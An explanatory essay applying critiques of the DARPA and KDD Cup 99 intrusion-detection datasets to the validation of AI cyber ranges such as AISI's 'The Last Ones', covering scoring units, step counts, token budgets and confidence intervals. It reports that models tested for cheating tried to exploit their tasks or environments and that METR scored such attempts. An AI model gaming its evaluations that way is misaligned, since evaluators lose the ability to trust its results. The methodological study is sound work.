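# What the critiques of the DARPA and KDD intrusion-detection datasets teach about validating AI cyber ranges

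## The DARPA evaluations, KDD Cup 99 and today's AI cyber ranges

The DARPA intrusion detection evaluations were two tests, in 1998 and 1999, of software that watches computer networks for attacks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for them, and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran them on a simulated network. The laboratory gave its recordings to other researchers. KDD Cup 99, a table of network connections derived from the 1998 recordings, became a standard benchmark for machine-learning detectors. Critics then showed that some detectors could score well on this material by recognising traces of the simulation instead of attacks. Governments and AI companies now face a version of the same problem when they use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well AI models can break into computers.

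### What an intrusion detector does

An intrusion detector examines a record of network or computer activity and raises an alarm when something in it looks like an attack. The record may be network traffic, which a machine called a sniffer copies as it passes, or the logs that an operating system keeps of its programs and users. Many detectors search the record for signatures, the patterns that known attacks leave behind. Anomaly detectors instead model ordinary activity and flag departures from it, which gives them some chance of catching an attack nobody has seen before.

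An intrusion detector has to catch attacks without raising too many false alarms. One that flagged every connection would miss nothing but be unusable. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues judged in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, the laboratory's account of the 1998 test, that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable, because analysts stop believing the alerts but still have to spend hours dismissing them. A fair test therefore needs plenty of harmless activity, called background traffic, and labels that reliably record which events are attacks. The team knew of no earlier evaluation that had tested many detectors against a wide variety of attacks, measured false alarms on realistic traffic as well as detections, and produced data that others could share. They followed the example of speech recognition, where they believed DARPA's yearly tests on common recordings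 had done a good deal to speed up progress.

### Why the laboratory made its own traffic

Lincoln Laboratory generated all the traffic for the DARPA evaluations, both attacks and background, on a private network with no link to the Internet. It had considered two ways of using real traffic. The first was to attack a working network while recording it, but the recordings would have exposed private information, and the attacks could have damaged systems that people depended on. The second was to remove confidential material from real recordings and insert attacks afterwards. Someone would have had to check every email, file transfer and browser session, and change every user name, file name and network address. The inserted attacks might also have introduced artefacts, which are features that come from the making of the test and have nothing to do with the attack itself. This risk was one of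 the laboratory's reasons for choosing synthetic traffic, but critics later found artefacts in that traffic.

Synthesis also helps with labels, since whoever launches the attacks knows when they began and which machine they hit, but labelling can still take a lot of work. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that staff had to annotate every attack packet in the 1998 data, partly with software and then with extensive correction by hand. A single day of the 1998 training data came with a list of more than 287,000 entries. In 1999 the team launched most attacks from one dedicated machine and recorded all its traffic, which separated the attack traffic from the rest almost automatically. Attacks typed at a victim's keyboard, or left behind by malicious software on an inside machine, still needed manual work.

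### A fictional air force base

The simulated site was called "Eyrie Air Force Base", and a router separated it from a simulated Internet. A few real computers on the base served as the main victims. In 1998 these were one machine each running Linux, SunOS and Solaris (the last two are versions of Unix), and the 1999 evaluation added a Windows NT machine. Their operating systems and weaknesses were real, and the attacks were actually run against them.

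Most of the other machines were simulated. One gateway computer inside the base simulated hundreds of PCs and workstations. Outside the base, a second gateway simulated hundreds of workstations, and a third simulated thousands of web servers. Changes to the Linux kernel let a single machine respond at many network addresses.

Scripts simulated programmers who edited and compiled code, secretaries who wrote documents and sent mail, and many other users who mostly read mail and browsed the web. The laboratory generated some of the email from the word-pair statistics of about 10,000 real messages and took other messages from public mailing lists. A program copied the web pages from thousands of popular sites. People performed the tasks that were too complicated to script, such as adding users or upgrading software.

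Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, list the features of the test traffic that they matched to measurements from one air force base in early 1998. These include the number of connections a day, the split among the main services, the rise and fall of traffic in 15-minute intervals, the frequency of Unix commands and how often users mistyped their passwords. They also adjusted the wording of mail and terminal sessions so that the traffic would produce false alarm rates like those of ASIM, a detector the Air Force already used. All of these are matches of totals and frequencies. They acknowledged that the test bed's network was flat, had no firewalls and did not represent an air force base, and they warned that its false alarm rates might not hold at any real site.

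### The 1999 test

The first evaluation, in 1998, provided seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 300 instances of 38 attack types. Six research groups took part. Their detectors performed moderately well on attacks that had appeared in the training data but poorly on many that had not, so the laboratory built the 1999 evaluation around new attacks.

This time participants received three weeks of training data. The first and third weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn normal activity, and the second contained labelled attacks. Two weeks of unlabelled test data followed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the download page for the recordings, lists 201 attack instances for those two weeks. Lippmann and colleagues report 58 attack types in their summary, but their tables and the download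 page each show about 56. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. They ran their detectors at their own sites, without knowing where the attacks were, and sent back lists of alerts.

Most of the attacks fell into four classes, which KDD Cup 99 later took over:

| Class | What the attacker does | Example from the test bed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Scans machines for addresses, open ports or known weaknesses | A sweep that tries one port after another |
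| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes a machine or a service | Roughly 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds |
| Remote to local | Gets into a machine on which the attacker has no account | One crafted email that adds an entry to the victim's password file |
| User to root | Turns an ordinary account into full administrator's control | Overflowing the memory of a badly written system program |

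The 1999 test added a class of attacks for the theft of files that were supposed to stay where they were under the base's security policy. It also included stealthy versions of many older attacks, such as a port scan that waited about a minute or more between packets.

An alert had to give a date, a time, the victim's network address and a score that rose with the detector's confidence. The laboratory counted it as a hit if it named the right victim and fell within the period of an attack, usually extended by 60 seconds on either side. The laboratory scored each system only on the kinds of attack that its designers had said it could detect. To compare systems, the evaluators lowered a threshold step by step from the highest score to the lowest and counted the detected attacks and false alarms at each level. The published figure for each system is the best detection rate it reached at no more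 than 10 false alarms a day.

Ten false alarms a day is a strict limit. The 1998 test data contained about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so a system at the limit would make one mistake in every 6,600 sessions. Almost all the 1999 systems nevertheless reached their highest detection rates within that limit. The best detectors in each class caught on average 72% of the old attacks run without disguise and 19% of the new ones. Lippmann and colleagues were uneasy that the systems kept their false alarms down so easily. They suspected that this was partly because the traffic was light and very regular in its make-up, and they planned to check the false-alarm rates on live networks.

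### From recordings to a table

More than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data by the time the laboratory wrote up the 1999 results. The most widely used version, though, was a table summarising connections, without the traffic itself. It was made for a 1999 contest at a conference on knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), which had 24 participants and needed data that pattern-recognition software could read. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, describes how Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues reduced about four gigabytes of compressed packet recordings, from the seven training weeks of 1998, to one row per connection. The training table has 4,898,431 rows, each with 41 features and a label, which is either "normal" or the name of a single attack type. A separate test table includes 14 attack types absent from the training table.

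The features come in three groups. Basic features describe the connection itself. Traffic features are statistics about other connections to the same host or service in the previous two seconds. These do not show a scan that tries one port a minute as clearly as a flood or a fast scan, so the table repeats the statistics over the last 100 connections, however long those took. Content features summarise the activity inside the connection, such as the number of failed logins. Detecting remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks requires these features, because such attacks typically take a single connection and hide in its data.

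The conversion changed the task. A detector at Eyrie had to find where attacks began in days of raw traffic and logs, but KDD contestants only had to classify events that someone had already separated and measured. The DARPA evaluators also counted an attack once however many packets it sent, whereas each row of the KDD table is a separate case. Lippmann and colleagues called the contest a "constrained intrusion detection task", which seems fair. The new format was also very convenient, since researchers could now publish on intrusion detection without processing raw traffic.

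A decade later, Tavallaee and colleagues noticed that published anomaly detectors were reaching detection rates of 98% with false alarms at 1%, yet few commercial products used the technique and practitioners did not think it mature. Part of the explanation is that at 66,000 normal sessions a day, a 1% false alarm rate means some 660 false alarms, far more than the 10 a day that the DARPA evaluators allowed. Tavallaee and colleagues also looked for the cause in the data, and found enough problems, above all duplicate records, to conclude that high scores on KDD Cup 99 were a poor guide to a detector's worth.

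### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In the cyber tests that governments now run on AI models, the software being tested is the attacker. It is an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to run commands, reads the output and decides what to try next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models for hacking ability since 2023. It began with written questions and soon moved to capture-the-flag tasks, a format long used in human hacking competitions.

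Ghanem (2025) describes the format in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The agent connects to a vulnerable server and has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag, a string of characters the designers have hidden there. A program then compares the agent's answer with the true string. This makes marking trivial, but an agent that got nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that never started. AISI sometimes breaks a task into checkpoints, or reads the agent's logs, to see how far the agent got.

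Ghanem had other criticisms of capture-the-flag tasks. Most involve only Linux servers, and at most a handful of them, all visible to one another. The tasks contain few false trails and seldom any monitoring that a careful intruder would need to avoid. Solutions to the public ones are on the Internet. AISI responded with cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into attack chains, with each step depending on earlier ones. Ghanem's plans called for firewalls between parts of the network, full virtual machines running different operating systems, and clues in one place that make sense only in another.

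Other groups have ranges too. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models used standard open-source tools to attack networks with dozens of hosts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is an open collection of ranges that includes real web vulnerabilities and internal networks like those of a company.

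The running example is AISI's range "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the steps lead across four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. AISI instructs the agent to attack and gives it a foothold inside the network, reasoning that intruders have many ways of getting one and that the interesting part comes afterwards. AISI also sets a token budget, which caps the amount of text the agent may read and write in one run. The size of this budget matters because, in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens.

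AISI reports success on "The Last Ones" as the number of attempts that completed all 32 steps and the average number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model and the first to complete all the steps, did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The average reflects partial progress that a single flag would not show, but it requires someone to have defined the route in advance. The security company SpecterOps, which AISI credits with designing and building the ranges for its research, advertises "known completion paths" for its scenarios on its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for triggering alarms.

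Eyrie tested how well detectors notice attacks, and "The Last Ones" tests how well AI models carry them out. These tasks are nearly opposite, but the two tests can be compared because they were built in similar ways. In both, the builders put vulnerable machines on an artificial network, knew the right answer in advance, and published a number that readers then apply to other networks. Detection rates at Eyrie and takeovers of a fictional company matter to an air force or a government only as evidence of what would happen on real networks.

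Scores can mislead in both settings. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat, and warned that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. A detector trained on the DARPA data could produce a similarly misleading score without any attempt to cheat, by learning incidental differences between the attacks and the background traffic. Evaluators in both settings therefore need to show that a score reflects skill rather than quirks of the test bed.

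## Stating what a test must show: detecting attacks and carrying them out

Evaluators can check a score only after they have written down what it is supposed to show. DARPA left this step unfinished when it called for detectors with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. John McHugh replied in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that the agency still had to specify "0.1% of what". A detector that raises one false alarm per thousand packets and one that raises one per thousand sessions would both meet the target, but a session usually contains many packets, so the first would raise far more false alarms on the same traffic.

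AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, spells out in full what one of its results means. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble those in AISI's suite of short, self-contained cyber exercises. The claim specifies the model, the budget, the success rate and the kind of task, and changing any of these makes it a different claim.

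The claim should also state the scoring rule. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted attempts to cheat as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate from the same runs rose above 270 hours, well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

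### Detection benchmarks and capability tests

The DARPA evaluations tested how well systems detect attacks, while AISI's ranges test how well AI models carry them out. McHugh wrote only about detectors, so the right-hand column of this table extends his questions to tests of attack capability.

| | Detection benchmark | Capability test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The detector can tell attacks from harmless activity | The agent can carry out this attack under these conditions |
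| One trial | One decision to raise an alarm or stay silent | Usually one run, which ends in success or when the budget is gone |
| Errors that matter | Missed attacks and false alarms | Failures by an agent that has the ability, and recorded successes that did not require it |
| Harmless activity | Essential, because all false alarms come from it | Optional, and no part of the score on "The Last Ones" |
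| A single success | Proves very little | Proves that the attack is possible for this agent on this network |

The errors in the two columns are made by different parties. In a detection test, the detector makes the errors and the benchmark counts them. In "The Last Ones", AISI does not score wrong moves, so an agent can try any number of exploits that don't work and use up only tokens. The error to worry about in a capability test is therefore the evaluator wrongly concluding that an agent has or lacks an ability.

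For a related reason, a single success is stronger evidence of an agent's ability than of a detector's. A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, so a catch is meaningful only when weighed against the number of false alarms. No strategy that simple should get an agent through 32 steps that depend on one another. One genuine completion therefore shows that the model can do it, though not how often. That already answers much of what a government wants to know about misuse, because a real attacker may be able to keep trying.

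### Packets, sessions and attacks

McHugh's question about the 0.1% was an instance of what statisticians call the unit-of-analysis problem, which here means deciding what the percentage is a percentage of. McHugh argued that evaluators cannot choose this unit independently of the detector. It should be whatever body of information the detector examines before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The detection rate is then the percentage of units containing traces of a real attack that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the percentage of all other units that do.

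Detectors differ in the unit of data they classify. A simple one looks for suspicious patterns in each packet and keeps no record of earlier packets, so it produces one decision per packet. A more elaborate one follows a connection from start to finish and compares the sequence with a model of an attack, so it produces one decision per session. A program that looks for tampering on a disk produces one decision per file or directory.

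Suppose a day's traffic consists of a million packets in 50,000 sessions, and a packet detector and a session detector each raise 50 false alarms. The packet detector's false alarm rate is 0.005% and the session detector's is 0.1%, but an analyst would have the same amount of work with either. McHugh also described a detector that dismisses all packets of certain protocols because no attack it is built to detect can use them. Counting those dismissals as decisions lowers the false alarm rate. The rate goes up again if a filter removes the same packets before they reach the detector, although the alarms have not changed.

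In 1998 Lincoln Laboratory scored every system session by session. McHugh objected that some attacks span several sessions. As he understood the rules, a detector that recognised such an attack only in its last session could not relabel the earlier ones. The lists of sessions also gave participants information that a real network would not.

In 1999 the laboratory dropped the session lists and reported false alarms per day, which McHugh thought was worse. The count was no longer divided by any measure of traffic, so it depended on how busy the network was, and editing the timestamps in the recordings could change it to any value. McHugh estimated that the simulated traffic ran at some tens of kilobits per second, and he expected that a link carrying megabits per second might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day.

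McHugh traced the use of alarms per day to software that detects particular words in speech. A military customer had noticed that operators could handle only so many alarms in a given time. One of the early researchers told McHugh that the measure was "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals". Alarms per day is useful for judging whether an analyst can keep up, and McHugh accepted it for that purpose if the evaluators stated the traffic rate. But he would have preferred to count all alerts, since analysts spend time on real attacks too.

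### Curves for detectors that answer yes or no

McHugh's other statistical objection concerned the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which the laboratory used to present its results. The technique comes from radar research during the Second World War. It plots the share of real signals a detector catches against the share of noise it mistakes for a signal, with one point for each alarm threshold, to show the available trade-offs between detections and false alarms.

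This works for a detector that gives graded scores, but many intrusion detectors have no threshold to move. A program that searches for a string of characters either finds it or does not, and McHugh saw no sense in saying that it had matched the string with 75% probability. Such a detector produces a single point on the graph, for example 60% of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Turning the point into a curve means drawing straight lines from it to the two corners of the graph where the detector never raises an alarm or always does. The lines have a mathematical meaning, since an operator who ignored half of all alarms at random would get the result halfway along the lower line. But nobody would run a detector that way, and the lines suggest settings that do not exist.

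According to McHugh, the laboratory conceded in August 1999 that single-point curves were not much use, but blamed the participants for submitting only zeros and ones. It asked for graded scores in the next round. One suggestion was that a detector tracking a four-stage attack could report a confidence of 0.25 after the first stage and 0.5 after the second. McHugh compared this to a program that searches for "abcd", finds "acbd" and reports a match with 50% confidence. Such a score measures progress through a pattern. Converting it to a probability requires knowing how often a partly completed pattern turns out to be an attack, and nobody had measured this in either the artificial traffic or the real traffic it was modelled on. McHugh allowed an exception for sensors known to miss some of the steps.

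### Steps, hosts, runs and tokens

Step counts on a cyber range can be misread in a similar way. An agent that averages 16 of 32 steps does not necessarily have a 50% chance of taking over the network. For example, two agents with ten runs each would both average 16 steps if agent A completed all 32 steps in five runs and none in the other five, while agent B stopped at step 16 every time. An attacker who can make five attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one takeover with agent A (1 − 0.5⁵) and no chance with agent B. However, agent B might be missing only one technique, in which case a slightly better version could complete all 32 steps.

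There are similar differences behind the real averages. In AISI's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and most of the six-step lead came from those three runs.

Steps are still worth reporting. An intruder halfway through an attack may already have stolen passwords, which is a real gain, unlike matching half a string. But the range's designers decided where each step begins and ends. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" into 9 milestones and measures progress by those instead. A phase divided into six steps counts six times as much as a one-step phase when progress is measured in steps, but the two may count equally when it is measured in milestones.

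McHugh's rule about denominators also applies to cyber ranges. The steps come in order, so a run that stalls at step 11 never attempts step 20. If four runs in ten reach step 20 and three of those get past it, the success rate at that step is three in four. Reporting it as three in ten would mix the difficulty of step 20 with that of the earlier steps.

A test could also count the hosts an attacker captures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the number of hosts on the range "The Last Ones" at roughly 20. The goal of this range is to steal data from one protected internal database, so the count would be a poor measure of whether the attacker succeeded, though it might be a fair measure of how much cleanup a company would have to do.

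The run is the natural unit for measuring complete attacks, but runs have no fixed size. Reporting results per run without the token budget is a bit like reporting false alarms per day without the traffic rate. The sample size can also depend on the budget. In AISI's April chart, the results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex come from 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million.

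Evaluators can vary a budget without inventing anything, which is an advantage over the confidence scores that Lincoln Laboratory asked for. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks. They counted a task as solved at a given cost only if the agent had spent that amount or less by the time it finished. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% at a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% at $2.10. The agents did not know their budgets, so applying a cap afterwards is a reasonable guide to how they would have performed under a real one.

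### AISI's results in 2026

Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" three times in April. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which succeeded in six of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, while AISI's May post gives three. By July, according to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole range.

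"Cooling Tower" is AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The early steps go through ordinary office IT. Neither the first Mythos Preview checkpoint nor GPT-5.5 completed it, and The Decoder reports that both got stuck on the IT steps rather than on the control system itself. In May, AISI announced that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed it in three of ten attempts.

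The newest results come from a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its 12th. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included as a control, failed every run, although it had come close to finishing "The Last Ones".

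The two Astra models have indistinguishable success rates but differ in time and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Once every run succeeds, only time and cost can still show progress on the same range.

### How much ten runs can establish

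Ten runs allow only a rough estimate of a success rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. It excludes success rates that are so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates that are too high by the same standard. For zero successes in ten runs, the upper limit *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 31%. Applied to AISI's counts, the method produces these intervals:

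| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May count | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
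| GPT-6.2 Astra | "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The increase from three completions to six is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the nine completions were distributed at random over the twenty runs, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably is better, though, since it also solved "Cooling Tower". The contrast on "Zero Energy" is much clearer. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, chance would not plausibly explain why it failed all of them while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its own.

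The interrupted GPT-6 Astra run raises a small unit-of-analysis problem, which is whether to count it as an attempt. Leaving it out is sensible if the fault had nothing to do with the model. If it counted as a failure, the result would be 11 of 12 and the lower limit would fall from 72% to about 62%. Evaluators should decide how to count interrupted runs before they see the results.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Each run therefore has to start from a freshly reset network, with the same model version, instructions and budget, and without any information from earlier runs. A server that was slow for one afternoon could break independence by spoiling several runs. Steps within a run are far from independent, because each depends on the ones before. Treating Mythos Preview's 220 completed steps out of 320 as 320 separate trials would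 give a margin of only about five percentage points either way, which is far too narrow.

Independent runs on one range also don't measure how results would vary between networks. The interval of 7% to 65% describes what might happen if AISI ran the same model on "The Last Ones" many more times. AISI handles this better for its suite of short tasks, where it repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the runs so that the error bars also reflect the choice of tasks. It could hardly do that with the two ranges it had in May, and it did not use them for its estimates of task length.

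A model that fails all ten attempts could still pose a serious threat, because the upper limit on its success rate is 31%. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. By AISI's July figures, a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price and a 1-in-20 success rate, an attacker would pay an average of about $1,700 per success if they could retry freely, though an alert defender might prevent that.

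### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

After Mythos Preview's first completions, AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had gained network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result supports little more than this. Under the conditions of the test, the conclusion is hard to dispute unless the agent found a way to finish without doing the work. A failed run has many more possible explanations than a successful one.

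An agent may fail a test because it never reached the part of interest. AISI noted that Mythos Preview's first failure on "Cooling Tower" did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. By McHugh's rule, the model had no trials on the industrial steps. To test those steps, evaluators could start some runs further along the route, with the access an agent would have gained by then.

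The budget may also have been too small. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. But a larger budget does not always help much. Kassianik and colleagues also gave agents a defender's job, answering questions about attacks recorded in a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

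Sometimes a model scores low because it declined to try. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues scored refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%, which they rightly attribute to a policy filter and not to a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.4% is even more misleading. The model succeeded in 11 of 117 attempts and refused the other 106. The score may be a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer could get out of the model, but it is nearly worthless as an estimate of its hacking skill. AISI avoids this problem on "Zero Energy" by disabling the safeguards, and says that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public can use them.

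Weak instructions or poor tools can also hold an agent back. In its July comparison of open-weight models, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thought its results were probably slightly too low. One of the models, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI noted that one cannot tell from such a curve whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

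The DARPA programme found a partial remedy for this in 1999. After the test, participants reviewed the attacks their detectors had missed and explained each miss. Many misses were deliberate, because the designers had followed instructions to work on detection methods rather than on covering every known attack. McHugh found this exercise more useful than the scores and suggested rescoring the systems with all easily fixable misses counted as hits. A similar exercise should work for agents. Evaluators could read the logs of failed runs, sort the failures by cause, and rerun those that a larger budget or a better tool might fix. If a model still fails, the case that it lacks the ability is much stronger.

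### Finding vulnerabilities

The search for unknown vulnerabilities falls between the two kinds of test. An agent that examines a program and lists suspected flaws works like a detector, because any item on the list may be wrong and somebody has to check it. A list of 12 suspected flaws, ten of them real, would help the program's maintainers a lot, but they might never read the same ten in a list of 2,000. Such a test therefore has to report false findings as well as true ones, and its designers have to decide whether to calculate rates per file, per function or per program.

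Missed flaws are harder to count than missed attacks were at Eyrie, since nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several advanced models look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. This is good evidence that the models can help defenders. The exercise does not give a detection rate, because there was no complete list of errors to compare the findings with.

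A test can avoid the problem of false findings by requiring a working attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's FrontierCyber benchmark, which sets concrete objectives on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. A mistaken suspicion achieves no objective and only uses up part of the agent's budget, so this is again a capability test. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities there that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Those failures are even harder to interpret than failures on "The Last Ones", where the designers built a route, because an unsolved FrontierCyber challenge may have no feasible solution.

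## Comparing the simulated network with real ones

A result from an artificial network applies to real ones only if the networks are alike in the ways that affect the result. Lincoln Laboratory said that the simulated traffic at Eyrie resembled traffic it had sampled at several air force bases. McHugh complained that the laboratory had given readers no way to check this claim, though he did not try to disprove it.

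### The laboratory's claim of similarity

McHugh found no statistics on the real traffic in the papers on the 1998 test, and no explanation of how the laboratory had judged the simulated traffic's similarity to it, apart from statements about the wording of email and the frequency of Unix commands. The laboratory's paper on the 1999 test listed more matched features, but all came from one base. McHugh (2004) still warned in the lecture slides *Pyrite or gold?* that the sample "may be as small as 1".

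The most serious gap concerned false alarms. McHugh thought the evaluators had to show that a detector would raise about as many on the synthetic traffic as on real traffic. The laboratory came closest when it adjusted the text of mail and terminal sessions to suit the Air Force's ASIM detector, but that is weak evidence of how detectors that examine packet headers would behave.

McHugh also calculated the average data rate for four of the 1998 training days, two with small files and two with large ones. The rates ranged from 8.8 to 51.4 kilobits a second for Eyrie, a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits a second. Even if Eyrie had only 200 workstations, each would have averaged about a quarter of a kilobit a second on the busiest of the four days, compared with about five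 at Portland State. An air force base may well use its network less than a university does, but McHugh found no discussion of data rates in anything the laboratory had published.

Real traffic also contains a good deal of harmless junk that network researchers call "crud". Badly written software sends storms of packets that look just like a deliberate flood. Some packets arrive in fragments although their headers forbid it, and resent data may differ from the original. A detector could reasonably raise an alarm at any of these, so leaving them out makes the test easier. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including them.

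The layout of the base gave detectors other advantages. Of about 120 attacks in the 1998 test data, 85 went to just three machines, and the simulated PCs received only probes. Participants could have cut false alarms by setting their detectors to watch only the regular targets, without getting any better at recognising attacks. McHugh accused nobody of doing this, but he thought the rules allowed it. With so few hosts, a detector that tracks every connection was also less likely to run out of memory. Because the network was flat, the laboratory could not directly run smurf, a well-known attack that tricks a whole network of machines into flooding a victim with replies.

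McHugh's answer to whether any of this mattered was "perhaps and perhaps not". Experimenters often work in contrived settings, usually to keep other influences out, but they must show that the setting did not produce the result. They normally do this with a small pilot study. For instance, the laboratory could have run a few detectors on both real and synthetic traffic, but McHugh found no sign that it had.

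### A university server as the standard

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) made the comparison that McHugh had found missing. They recorded traffic at the main server of the computer science department at the Florida Institute of Technology. The server hosted several thousand web pages and some staff accounts. Most of the data came from 50 recordings of two million packets each, made on weekdays over ten weeks in late 2002. They compared this traffic, mainly the requests coming in from outside, with the two attack-free weeks of the 1999 DARPA data.

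| Property of the incoming traffic | Simulated base | University server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
| Browsers and other programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the SSH remote-login program | 1 | 32 |
| Packets with checksum errors | None | About 0.02% |
| Packets sent in fragments | None | 0.45% |

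The time-to-live value is a counter that routers reduce as they pass a packet on, so that lost packets eventually expire. The window size is how much data the other machine may send at once. A checksum is a number computed from a packet's contents to detect damage in transit. Mahoney and Chan found no checksum errors in about 12 million simulated packets. Their figure for errors in the real server's traffic is probably too low, because they had kept only the first 200 bytes of each packet and could not check longer packets.

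The simulated traffic was also tidier in ways that are harder to count. Every web request at Eyrie had the same form, down to the capitalization and spacing, while the university server received requests with misspelled keywords, missing line endings and commands that do not exist.

### Why growth matters more than a count

The counts in the table are not quite comparable because the university sample was larger, with 210,297 requests to open a connection against 50,650 in the simulation. A longer recording nearly always contains more addresses, so Mahoney and Chan also looked at when new values appeared.

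At Eyrie, half of the 29 client addresses had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, leaving few new ones to appear later. At the university, 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the data, and 45% appeared in only one connection. The number of known addresses was apparently still rising steadily when the recording ended.

This difference matters because many anomaly detectors treat new values as suspicious. Mahoney and Chan's own detectors give a new value a score of *tn*/*r*, where *n* is the number of training observations, *r* is the number of different values among them, and *t* is the time since a new value last appeared. Suppose the sequence so far is A, A, B, B, B and the next value is C. There were five observations and two different values, and the last new value, the first B, came three steps before C. The score for C is therefore 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. It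 would be much higher after thousands of observations without a new value, as at Eyrie.

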